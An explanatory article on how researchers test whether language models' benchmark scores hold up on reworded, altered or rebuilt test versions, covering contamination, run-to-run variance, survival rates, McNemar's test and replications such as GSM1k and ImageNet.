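# Whether correct model answers hold up on harder, independently built versions of a test

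## What a second test can show about a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. A model may score well because it has a method that works on similar problems, because the questions were in its training data, or because it depends on details of their wording that happen to lead to the right answer. To find out which, researchers test the model again on rewritten, rebuilt or harder versions of the questions and see which of its correct answers hold up. Most of this work concerns mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

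GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, includes this problem: Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make per day? A model answers $18, which is correct because she has 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs left to sell. Li, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Plus*, used this problem to show how many variations one question can yield, and the first three versions below follow theirs. The new question comes from GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built to match GSM8K.

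| Version | What changes | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | The same facts in other sentences | 18 | Whether the answer depends on the phrasing |
| New numbers | 20 eggs, five eaten, six baked, $3 each | 27 | Whether the model can carry out the method on other values |
| Added condition | Two more eggs a day go into a hair mask | 14 | Whether the model can fit in another step |
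| New question | Lee owns 6 shares that cost $40 each. What selling price per share makes $24? | 44 | Whether the skill extends to other problems of the same kind |
| Stricter grading | Only the grading: the grader also reads the working | 18, with sound steps | Whether the reasoning supports the answer |

GSM8K is the original test here, and each row is a variant of it or of one of its questions. The reworded problem is an answer-preserving rewrite, the problem with new numbers is a changed-numbers variant, and the problem with the hair mask is a harder variant. A rebuilt test is a whole set of new questions, like the one about Lee, written to the original test's recipe. Some variants are hard to classify. For example, *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) turns a problem about a spreading plague into one about a spreading rumour, which changes the facts but keeps every number and the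 answer.

Stricter grading matters because a model can easily reach 18 through faulty reasoning, such as adding the 16 eggs to the 2 dollars, and a grader that checks only the final number gives it full marks. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, call such responses false positives. They also found false positives on competition problems, including solutions that jump to the correct result with no derivation, which they link to recalled answers. A grader who reads the working can also give partial credit when the final answer is wrong. On the 0-to-3 scale in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), correct reasoning with a slip in the last calculation earns a 2.

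### How a benchmark produces a score

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat a benchmark as a task together with a metric in *Measuring what Matters*, their review of 445 language-model benchmarks. In GSM8K, the task is to answer short word problems and the metric is exact match. A program extracts the model's final answer to each question, or item, and compares it with the right answer in the answer key. Accuracy is the share of items on which the two match. The program can make extraction errors, as Zhang and colleagues' program did when it took the last number in each response and marked some right answers wrong because of their format.

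Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark's items are a sample from a much larger set of questions its makers could have asked. The score is interesting as an estimate of how the model does on problems like the one about Janet's eggs, not just on that problem, so a second sample can test it.

A model may also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. It writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes each choice as a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the likeliest token and so give the same response, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to the server, which processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is.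 The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the order matters because computers round. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 instead of 0.1. Such a difference can change one token and, as a result, the rest of the response. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-programming agents, 11.5% of 980 tasks passed in one of two runs and failed in the other, with the same model at temperature 0.

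So a score contains two kinds of luck: how the runs went, and which questions the test happened to include. Suppose a test has $N$ items and the model answers each one $R$ times. The variance of its score is then

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \mu_w/R}{N},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the model's chance of success differs between items and $\mu_w$ is the average variance between runs on a single item. Repeated runs shrink only the $\mu_w$ term. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both quantities for 16 models on 99 programming problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by just 14%. Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems.

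### Contamination and test overfitting

Contamination means that test questions, their answers or close copies of them are in the model's training data. Test overfitting means that the model does better on the original test than on equally hard new questions of the same kind. People often use the terms interchangeably, but either can occur without the other.

The most direct evidence of contamination comes from models that recite the test. For *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave base models (models that have had only their first, general stage of training) a few solved examples and a question, then let them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of the GSM8K test questions with their reference answers, none of which were in its input. When the researchers gave no credit for recited items, its GSM8K score fell from 91 to 17. The 17 is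 a lower bound on the model's ability, since a model may also be able to solve a question it has memorised.

Contamination can raise scores. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately put benchmark items into the training data, and concludes that models memorise and use them. But a sufficiently capable model may gain little from it. Zhang and colleagues saw minimal overfitting in the leading models of 2024, and lean towards the view that these models had learned to reason well enough to solve new problems, whether or not GSM8K had leaked into their training data.

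Overfitting without contamination comes from reusing the test. A developer might train forty versions of a model, score them all on GSM8K and release the best one. Even if no test question entered any training set, the winner probably owes part of its lead to luck, and its score should fall on new items. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, study this "winner's curse" on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 tasks and 173 entries, they estimate that the top score of 79.2% is 0.9 percentage points too high. Keeping the test private does not prevent this inflation, because it comes from sampling noise.

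Reuse gets more dangerous when developers look at the scores and then decide what to try next. From that point the model is no longer independent of the test set, and, as *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains, the usual statistical guarantees stop applying directly. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give a bound that makes the problem concrete. If a developer fixes a list of $M$ candidate models before seeing any scores on $n$ test items, then with probability $1-\delta$ every candidate's measured accuracy lies within

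$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy. For GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 3.7 percentage points for one candidate and 6.3 for a thousand. Feedback increases the number of candidates that could have come up. Fifty rounds in which the developer learns only "better" or "not better" allow up to 2⁵⁰ different histories, and the bound rises to about 12 points.

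These are worst cases, and the effect has been much smaller in practice. Bertran and colleagues cite earlier work in which gains on heavily reused benchmarks mostly carried over to fresh data. They attribute this to the simplicity of winning recipes. An AI agent given a summary of at most 32 tokens could largely reproduce the result of another agent's long search, and so short a summary has little room for quirks of the test. They could also induce overfitting deliberately. When they gave agents access to the validation data (the items used for choosing between models) and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Ordinary selection by score could therefore plausibly produce a small gap, but it is a poor explanation for a very large one.

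Developers can also train on imitations of the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing", a term it also uses for other ways of tuning a model to a benchmark without training on the test items themselves. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) has a similar category, "biased overtraining". If a model does equally well on new questions of the same kind after such training, the training was ordinary practice and doesn't deserve the bad name.

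### Why a drop has several explanations

Suppose a model is marked right on the original duck problem and wrong on the version with the hair mask. It may have memorised the original and given the stored answer, 18. Or its method may have depended on familiar wording, so it missed a sentence that such problems don't usually contain. The variant is also harder, and the extra subtraction gives any solver one more chance to make a mistake. The answer key might also be wrong. If the variant's author added the hair mask but left the answer as 18, the model's answer of 14 was correct. Finally, the failure may be due to chance, since a model that solves this problem nineteen times in twenty will still sometimes get it wrong.

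A single wrong answer is consistent with all five explanations, and adding up a thousand of them does little to separate the causes. If accuracy falls from 95% to 87%, all five may have contributed to the eight-point drop. Using more items reduces the role of chance but does not separate the other four causes. The causes can also offset each other. People under time pressure solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8K problems in fifteen minutes (4.36 against 4.07), and a slightly easier variant can hide a little memorisation. The absence of a drop is therefore weaker evidence of a sound method than it looks.

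The type of variant doesn't settle why a score drops, because edits rarely change only one thing. For example, one of Li and colleagues' edits changes 16 eggs to 1,600. The method is the same, but language models have tended to make more mistakes with larger numbers, so part of any drop may be a difficulty shift, meaning that the variant is harder for every solver. Rewording can disrupt the recall of a memorised question, but it can also disrupt a brittle method on a question the model never saw. In both cases, the model gets the original right and the rewrite wrong. Defects in the variants are also common enough to matter. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 draft their variants, and human annotators revised 18.85% of them.

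Chance also affects scores differently on reworded and rebuilt tests. A reworded version of GSM8K keeps the same underlying problems. If GSM8K happens to contain many problems that suit a certain model, the reworded version does too, so chance can lower the score only through variation between runs. A rebuilt test uses new problems, so the model also loses any advantage it had from a lucky selection of questions. We should therefore expect the top model on a leaderboard to lose more on a rebuilt test than on a reworded one, even if it has memorised nothing.

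Separating the causes of a score drop requires evidence beyond the drop itself, such as how people do on both versions or how often the model fails the unchanged question. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested two older models trained only on data from before 2021, before GSM8K existed, and found little difference between their scores on the two tests.

### What makes a variant independent

How independent a variant is depends on who wrote it, what material they used, and whether any model's answers were used to choose which items to keep.

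A language model that writes test questions may produce ones it is more likely to answer correctly. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 87.4% on its own variants and 85.6% after people had corrected them, so any advantage was small. Zhang and colleagues avoided this risk by using only human writers. They also had other people solve each problem without seeing the intended solution, and discarded the problem if the answers differed.

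A paraphrase of a faulty question is usually faulty too, so a rewritten test inherits errors from its source. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* reports an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, contain errors. A rebuilt test has new questions but otherwise deliberately follows the original's design. GSM1k's writers, for example, saw three GSM8K problems and had to invent new ones of similar difficulty. They imitated the style well enough that annotators asked to pick the one GSM1k question out of five succeeded only 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

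Selection by models' answers is the easiest of these to overlook. Singh and colleagues test their candidate variants on three models and treat those that all three solve as possibly too easy. At the strictest setting, they discard all of those variants. They sensibly exclude the three models from the later evaluation, but this does not remove the bias. The original questions went through no such filter, so the variants contain a larger share of questions that language models get wrong, and even a model with a perfectly general method could score lower on them. This kind of filtering is fine for building a demanding test, as when MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, dropped 5,886 questions that most of eight screening models had answered correctly. It is a problem when someone reads the resulting drop in scores as a measure of memorisation.

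### Two kinds of stability

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) and Lin's *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) apply two kinds of reliability from psychology to language models. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between repeated uses of the same test, and parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between alternate versions meant to measure the same thing. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, call the corresponding properties of a model sampling stability and perturbation stability.

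Sampling stability is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the identical benchmark question repeatedly. Perturbation stability, or invariance, is how often it gives the same answer when the question is rewritten in ways that should not change the answer. Failures of invariance can look absurd. Lin cites work in which models changed their moral judgments when the label "Case 1" became "(A)".

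Studies measure stability in different ways. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) use the probability that two runs on an item are both right or both wrong. If the model solves the item with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, this equals $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, or 0.82 for $p = 0.9$. If a model outputs 14 on one run of the original duck problem and 20 on the next, this measure counts the runs as agreeing because both answers are wrong. A measure that compares the answers themselves would count a disagreement.

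A model can also be stable and wrong. One that has memorised "18" may repeat it on every run and every paraphrase, and so look perfectly stable. It will also give 18 for the hair-mask version, which has a different right answer, so perturbation stability makes sense only for rewrites that don't change the right answer.

A model's consistency across rewrites should be compared with its consistency on the identical question. If it repeats its answer to the identical question 90% of the time and keeps it across rewrites 88% of the time, the wording accounts for very little of the change in its answers. If the first figure is 99%, the same 88% suggests that its answers depend on wording, or that the rewrites changed more than intended.

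## Counting which correct answers survive

To find out which correct answers hold up, researchers have to match the two tests item by item. The model may get an item right on both tests, only the original, only the variant, or neither. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) published the number of items in each of these four groups for Jev 1.14, a model that picks from supplied options instead of writing an answer. They asked it 1,700 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with the options in reverse order.

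| | Right on the variant | Wrong on the variant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | s = 747 | b = 113 | 860 |
| Wrong on the original | c = 120 | 720 | 840 |

With $N$ items in all, three measures follow:

$$\text{survival rate} = \frac{s}{b+s}, \qquad \text{loss rate} = \frac{b}{b+s}, \qquad \text{net drop} = \frac{b-c}{N}.$$

Jev's survival rate was 747/860, or 86.9%, and its loss rate was 13.1%. The net drop, which is the difference between the two accuracy scores, was −0.4 percentage points. Jev's score rose slightly because it lost 113 correct answers but gained 120 others. If it had lost the same 113 and gained none, its loss rate would still have been 13.1%, but its score would have fallen by 6.6 points. A study should therefore report both b and c.

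Counting which correct answers survive requires a link between each variant question and an original one. A rebuilt test has no such links, so it can show a net drop in score but not a survival rate.

The loss rate also depends on how many variants of each question the model has to get right. Song and colleagues used eight option orders and counted an answer as retained only if it was right in all of them. By that standard, Jev 1.14 lost 239 of its 860 correct answers, or 27.8%, about twice the loss from reversal alone. Much of that increase could come from giving each answer more chances to fail. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 30% chance of failing at least once in seven more attempts, even if the question stays the same.

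### Why correct answers fail on an unchanged question

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest with no changes. Opus 5 correctly rejected 9 of 18 flawed mechanics problems in the first run and 8 in the second, but it gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. It must therefore have lost four correct answers and gained three, so only five of the original nine survived.

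Eighteen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but we should expect some loss. The items a model got right in one run include some it solved by luck, and it will fail some of those next time. It will also solve some items that it failed the first time through bad luck.

The size of the effect follows from how the model's chance of success varies between items. Let $p$ be that chance for a given item, and suppose that separate runs on the same item are independent. The probability that a randomly chosen item comes out right in the first run is $E[p]$, the average of $p$ over items. The probability that it comes out right in both runs is $E[p^2]$. Dividing the second by the first gives the survival rate for an unchanged question, which is the re-run baseline:

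$$P(\text{right again} \mid \text{right once}) = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}.$$

The baseline is 100% only if the model always solves or always fails each item. Otherwise, the expected numbers of losses and gains from one run to the next are both $N \cdot E[p(1-p)]$, where $N$ is the number of items and $p$ is the model's chance of solving a given item. Random variation between runs therefore cancels out of the net drop on average but still contributes to the loss rate.

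A model might always solve 50 of the items on a 100-item test and solve the other 50 half the time. In the first run, it gets 75 right on average, made up of the 50 it always solves and 25 of the others. In the second run, it solves the same 50 again but, on average, only 12.5 of those 25. The baseline survival rate is therefore 62.5/75, or 83.3%. A study that found 83% survival on paraphrased items would be wrong to attribute more than a small part of the 17% loss to the wording.

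One remedy is to keep only items that the model solves in four runs out of four. An item with $p = 0.5$ passes that filter one time in sixteen, so about 3 of the uncertain items remain beside the 50 sure ones. Survival in a fifth, unchanged run is then

$$\frac{E[p^5]}{E[p^4]} = \frac{50 + 50/32}{50 + 50/16} \approx 97\%.$$

The filter makes losses much easier to interpret, but it also removes most of the items that the model solves only some of the time. A change of wording may matter most for these items. The survival rate after filtering therefore covers only the model's reliable answers, which are just some of the answers behind its original score.

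In practice nobody knows $p$, but repeated runs give an estimate of the baseline. If the model solved item $i$ in $k_i$ of $R$ runs, the estimate is

$$\frac{\sum_i k_i(k_i-1)}{(R-1)\sum_i k_i}.$$

This measure counts how often a correct answer in one run is matched by a correct answer to the same item in another run. Squaring each item's observed success rate instead would overstate the figure, because it partly compares each run with itself.

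The baseline can be far below 100%. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test for AI agents that use a scientific simulator, reports four runs of GPT-5.1 on its 200 questions. The model got 42 right every time, 40 wrong every time, and the other 118 right in one, two or three of the runs. The formula gives a baseline between 59% and 77%, depending on how many of those 118 were right once, twice or three times. If 70% of GPT-5.1's correct answers survived on a variant, the loss might be no greater than rerunning the original questions would produce.

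For a variant, let $q$ be the model's chance of solving the changed version of an item. The expected survival rate is then $E[pq]/E[p]$, and it falls short of the baseline by

$$\frac{E[p(p-q)]}{E[p]}.$$

This excess loss is the average fall in the model's chance of success, with more weight on items it was likely to solve. It can be positive even when the net drop is zero, if the variant makes some items harder for the model and others easier. Changing the order of the answer options seems to do this. Song and colleagues also tested twelve models built to imitate Jev, and compared eight option orders with eight identical requests. These models chose the same option all eight times on 91.9% to 100% of questions when the order was fixed, but lost 23.2% to 64.2% of their initial correct answers when it changed. Their accuracy moved by no more than 2.18 points. Random variation between runs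 can't explain losses that large, because the models' answers to identical requests were so consistent.

### An example with reworded GSM8K problems

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) rewrote 677 GSM8K problems without changing the answers. They replaced the characters' names in 341 problems and changed the format of numbers in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They tested three small open models and counted a "flip" whenever a model answered the original correctly and the rewrite incorrectly. The number of flips is b in the table above.

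| Model | All flips | Names changed | Number format changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These percentages are shares of all pairs, including those where the model got the original wrong. Mistral-7B's 305 flips, for example, are 45.1% of all 677 pairs. A loss rate would instead be the share of a model's correct answers that flipped, but Han and colleagues don't report the models' accuracy on the originals. Mistral-7B's loss rate would be 75% if it solved 60% of the originals, or 56% if it solved 80%. They also don't report how many wrong answers became right, so in most cases the net drop is unknown.

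In the number-format group, Mistral-7B solved the original but failed the rewrite on 63.1% of the questions. It must therefore have solved at least 63.1% of the originals and at most 36.9% of the rewrites. Its accuracy fell by at least 26 points, which is a lot for a change from "$5" to "5 dollars". Before attributing the whole drop to weak reasoning, it would be worth checking that the program extracting the answers handled both versions equally well.

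Han and colleagues used greedy decoding (temperature 0), which removes the random draw as a cause of flips, but rounding can still change the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured this effect by varying the type and number of graphics processors and the batch size. With greedy decoding in a common 16-bit number format, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a competition mathematics test had a standard deviation of up to 9%. In a 32-bit format, the variation nearly disappeared. Han and colleagues used a different 16-bit format and shorter problems, so the effect on their results may well have been smaller, but they report no re-run to check this.

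Greedy decoding also hides how close a model was to giving a different answer. Suppose a model would give the right answer 51% of the time and a particular wrong one 49% of the time. If the answer is a single token, greedy decoding returns the right answer on every run, so the re-run baseline is 100%. Yet almost any edit to the question could switch the model to the wrong answer. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a similar example with true-or-false questions, where the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

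A better control under greedy decoding is a second, unrelated edit that should be harmless. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed almost as many answers (14.1%), so the first result is weak evidence of gender bias. Their flip rate counts any change of answer, including a switch between two wrong ones, so it isn't comparable with Han and colleagues' figures. The name changes in *Fragile Reasoning* can partly serve as this kind of control. All three models flipped much more often when the number format changed than when the names did, which suggests that the format has an effect beyond that of editing the question. The comparison would be stronger if both edits had been made to the same problems.

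### How to run the comparison

The first step is to run every item several times on both tests, including items the model got wrong at first. A study that keeps only the correct items can't observe changes from wrong to right. Both tests should use the same prompt, temperature, output limit, grader and hardware. If one run is used to select the correct items, the baseline has to come from a different run, because the selected items necessarily score 100% on the first.

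Zhou found that two or three runs were enough to estimate how much results vary between runs, and that repetition did little to make a single score more precise. Repetition can help much more when comparing two scores on the same questions. Pairing the results by question cancels out much of the variation in difficulty, so run-to-run luck makes up a larger share of the remaining noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example from HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. For two models near 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to reach the usual 5% significance level. Either pairing the results or averaging over runs alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang compares two models on one test, but the same reasoning applies to one model on two closely matched versions.

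McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, checks whether the net drop could be due to chance. It uses only the items whose result changed. If neither version is harder for the model, each of these is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a fair coin toss. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) contrasts a split of 11 to 1 with one of 25 to 15. The difference is ten items in both cases, but a fair coin produces a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 only 0.6% of the time, against about 15% for 25 to 15. For larger counts, researchers usually compare

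$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The software library *evalci* (2026) switches to this formula once 25 items have changed, and calculates the coin-toss probability exactly below that.

For Jev's reversed options the formula gives 0.15, which is far from significant. That correctly answers whether accuracy changed, but not whether 113 losses are more than re-running would produce. The way to test this is to take the items the model solved in a first run and compare a second run on the original with a run on the variant. Of 400 such items, for example, 360 might survive the re-run and 340 the variant. If 45 survive only the re-run and 25 survive only the variant, McNemar's test on those two numbers gives $\chi^2 = 5.2$ and a p-value of about 0.02. The variant's survival rate of 85% is then credibly below the baseline of 90%. A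 non-significant result would not be enough to show that the two rates are equal. That requires an equivalence margin, which is a difference fixed in advance as too small to matter.

McNemar's test assumes that the items are independent and that each has a single result per test. Five paraphrases of the duck problem break the first assumption, because a model that can't do the problem will probably fail all five. Miller shows how much this can matter on MGSM, a test that presents the same 250 mathematics problems in several languages, for 2,500 questions. The standard error was 0.86 points when the questions were treated as independent, but rose to 1.62 after allowing for the shared problems.

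The usual solution is to resample by source question. The researcher draws original questions at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the real test, and includes every variant and run of each question drawn. They then recalculate the survival rate, the baseline and the difference between them. Song and colleagues repeated this process 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. This method also avoids making the same mistake with repeated runs. Zhou found that counting every run as a separate item gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for conclusions about new problems.

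### Comparing models with different starting scores

A single percentage can rank two models in either order. Here are two invented models on a test of 1,000 items:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 900 | 500 |
| Right, then wrong on the variant | 90 | 75 |
| Flips as a share of all items | 9% | 7.5% |
| Loss rate | 10% | 15% |
| Loss rate when the question is unchanged | 4% | 14% |
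| Excess loss | 6 points | 1 point |

Model A looks worse by its share of flips, partly because it had more correct answers to lose, while Model B looks worse by its loss rate. But nearly all of B's losses also occur when the questions don't change, and the variant does far more harm to A. The same caution applies to *Brittlebench* (2026), in which GPT-5 in its minimal-thinking mode started with high accuracy and had the largest absolute declines, because a model that starts with very low accuracy can't fall as far.

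The models' correct answers also come from different questions. A weak model mostly gets easy questions right, while a strong model also gets some hard ones right, and those answers are more likely to become wrong on the new version. Song and colleagues therefore also compared their models on only the questions that every model had answered correctly at first. Four general-purpose language models still kept more of these answers than Jev did. This comparison is fairer, but it still needs a baseline, because one model may have solved a shared question reliably and another by luck.

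Consistency scores have a related problem because they closely track accuracy. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six datasets, with 24 versions of each prompt, and measured how often a model gave the same answer to all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency, and they conclude that robustness mostly comes with mastery of a task. They also argue that the models were more consistent than high accuracy would produce by chance. On film reviews, for example, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and fully consistent on 81% to 94% of items, while chance would give 33% to 54%.

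That chance level is too low because it assumes that a model is equally likely to succeed on every item. A model that always solves 95% of the items and always fails the rest would be perfectly consistent if asked each question 24 times in the same words, but the same calculation would predict only 29% consistency. Re-running the unchanged prompts would have given a fairer comparison. The data do contain evidence that consistency depends on more than accuracy. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, two OpenAI models differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%.

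Guessing adds a further distortion on multiple-choice tests. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) adjust for it in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* by calculating how much of a model's above-chance accuracy remains. With three options, chance is 33.3%. A model that falls from 90% to 60% keeps 47% of its above-chance accuracy, and one that falls from 60% to 45% keeps 44%, so the two are about equally affected even though the first lost twice as many points. But the adjustment uses total scores, so like the net drop, it misses changes in which questions the model gets right. For Jev 1.14 with its options reversed, the result would be slightly above 100%.

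## Rebuilding a test with new questions of the same kind

A rebuilt test shows whether a model's score carries over to questions the model can't have memorised, but not which individual answers hold up. The main difficulty is making the new questions as hard as the old ones. If they are even slightly harder, scores will fall for every model, including those that memorised nothing.

### How to rebuild a test

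1. Recover the original recipe: where the items came from, what instructions the writers had, and how the makers checked and discarded items.
2. Collect new items by following that recipe, with new writers or source material that the original makers didn't use.
3. Match the difficulty, usually by how often people solve the items or how many steps the solutions take.
4. Keep the new items private until the testing is over.
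5. Test many models on both versions, with the same prompt and grader.

Test questions are hard to keep completely private because testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on these questions, but as a precaution they kept some finished problems out of GSM1k.

Testing many models matters because the drop for any single model is ambiguous. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the drop into three parts. In terms of accuracy, their formula is

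$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{inflation}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{recipe difference}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling luck}}.$$

Here $A_S$ and $A_{S'}$ are the model's accuracies on the original and rebuilt tests. $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ are the accuracies it would have on unlimited supplies of items from the original and rebuilt recipes. Inflation covers anything that makes the original items unusually favourable to the model, such as test overfitting. The recipe difference includes any change in difficulty, and sampling luck depends on which new items the researchers happened to collect.

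Researchers observe only the total change in score between the two tests, but comparing models can help to separate the effect of a difficulty shift from that of memorisation. A difficulty shift should affect models of similar ability about equally, while memorisation should affect mainly the models trained on the original questions.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

GSM1k was inspired by earlier work on image classifiers, models that assign a picture to a category such as "goldfish". By 2018, researchers had compared classifiers on the same two test sets for almost a decade, often adjusting their models in response to the scores. The two sets were CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in a thousand. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test for CIFAR-10 and found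 that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points for a broad range of models.

A year later they extended the experiment to ImageNet. They took the new photographs from Flickr, the original source, using only those uploaded in a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then followed the original instructions to pick out the photographs that showed the right object. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers labelled the new images, a job students had done for the original test. The new tests had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and every model did worse on them than on the originals.

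| Test | Model | Original | Rebuilt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Sampling luck can't explain drops of this size, since 10,000 images give a margin of error of about one point. Years of tuning on the same test images are also unlikely to be the main cause, because later models came out of more rounds of tuning but generally lost less than earlier ones. The ranking of models hardly changed. The best ImageNet model fell only to third place, and AlexNet stayed at 64th.

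A model at 98% has few correct answers at risk, so a smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean that it copes better with new images. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older method's did not quite double. Recht and colleagues also point out that the ranking would look just as stable if tuning had inflated every score by about the same amount.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" attributes the drop in accuracy mainly to differences in how the two tests were built, and its data show how sensitive scores are to such differences. For each photograph, the researchers recorded the selection frequency, which is the share of workers who said that it showed the named object. They then built three versions of the new test from the same pool of photographs. Compared with the original test, accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version with an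 average selection frequency of 0.73, 3.2 points lower on the version with 0.85, and 2.1 points higher on the version with 0.93. The labels were correct in all three versions, so scores changed by about 14 points depending on which correctly labeled photographs were kept.

The main version was the one with 0.73, because the original images averaged 0.71 when the same workers judged them. By that measure, the new images looked slightly easier than the originals, if anything. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that this match was misleading. The paper gives the analogy of matching two piles of coins, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads all ten times, the kept coins match the trick coins on the recorded flips but will land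 heads only half the time on later flips.

The photographs had the same problem because only about ten workers had judged each one. Most photographs in the Flickr pool were less clear than those in ImageNet, so a Flickr photograph with a high selection frequency had often just been lucky in its judges. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, a share

$$\frac{k}{n+k}$$

of the chosen photographs is no clearer than the unfiltered pool. Here $n$ is the number of judges per photograph, and $k$ is larger when the photographs in the pool are more alike. In their illustration $k$ is 4, so with ten judges the share is 29%.

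To check this on the real images, they collected new judgments from 40 workers per photograph. The original images now had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new images were harder to recognise. Correcting for this difference shrank the drop in model accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6 (±1.5). Repeating the selection with five judges instead of ten increased the drop from 12 points to 14, as we would expect if noisy judgments were responsible.

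The same thing can happen on a test with written questions. Suppose researchers want problems that 90% of people solve, and choose them by giving each problem in a large pool of harder ones to ten people. They will choose some problems only because those ten people happened to solve them, so the new test will be harder than intended. Researchers should therefore check the difficulty again with different people after choosing the problems.

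### How much reusing a test inflates scores

Randomly splitting one test set avoids the problem of matching the difficulty of two. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, divides each test set into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition and their private ones only at the end. If the division is random, the two parts differ only by chance, so a systematic gap between the scores is evidence of overfitting to the public part.

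*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 of these competitions and found little overfitting. In the 34 scored by accuracy, the average gap was mostly within two points and was about as likely to favour the private part as the public one. Five competitions had larger gaps, but one had not split its data at random and the others had very little independent test data, including one whose roughly 4,000 recordings came from just seven people. Among the top tenth of entries, which should be the most overfitted, the gaps in the four largest competitions were only about one point, even though one had received 35,000 submissions.

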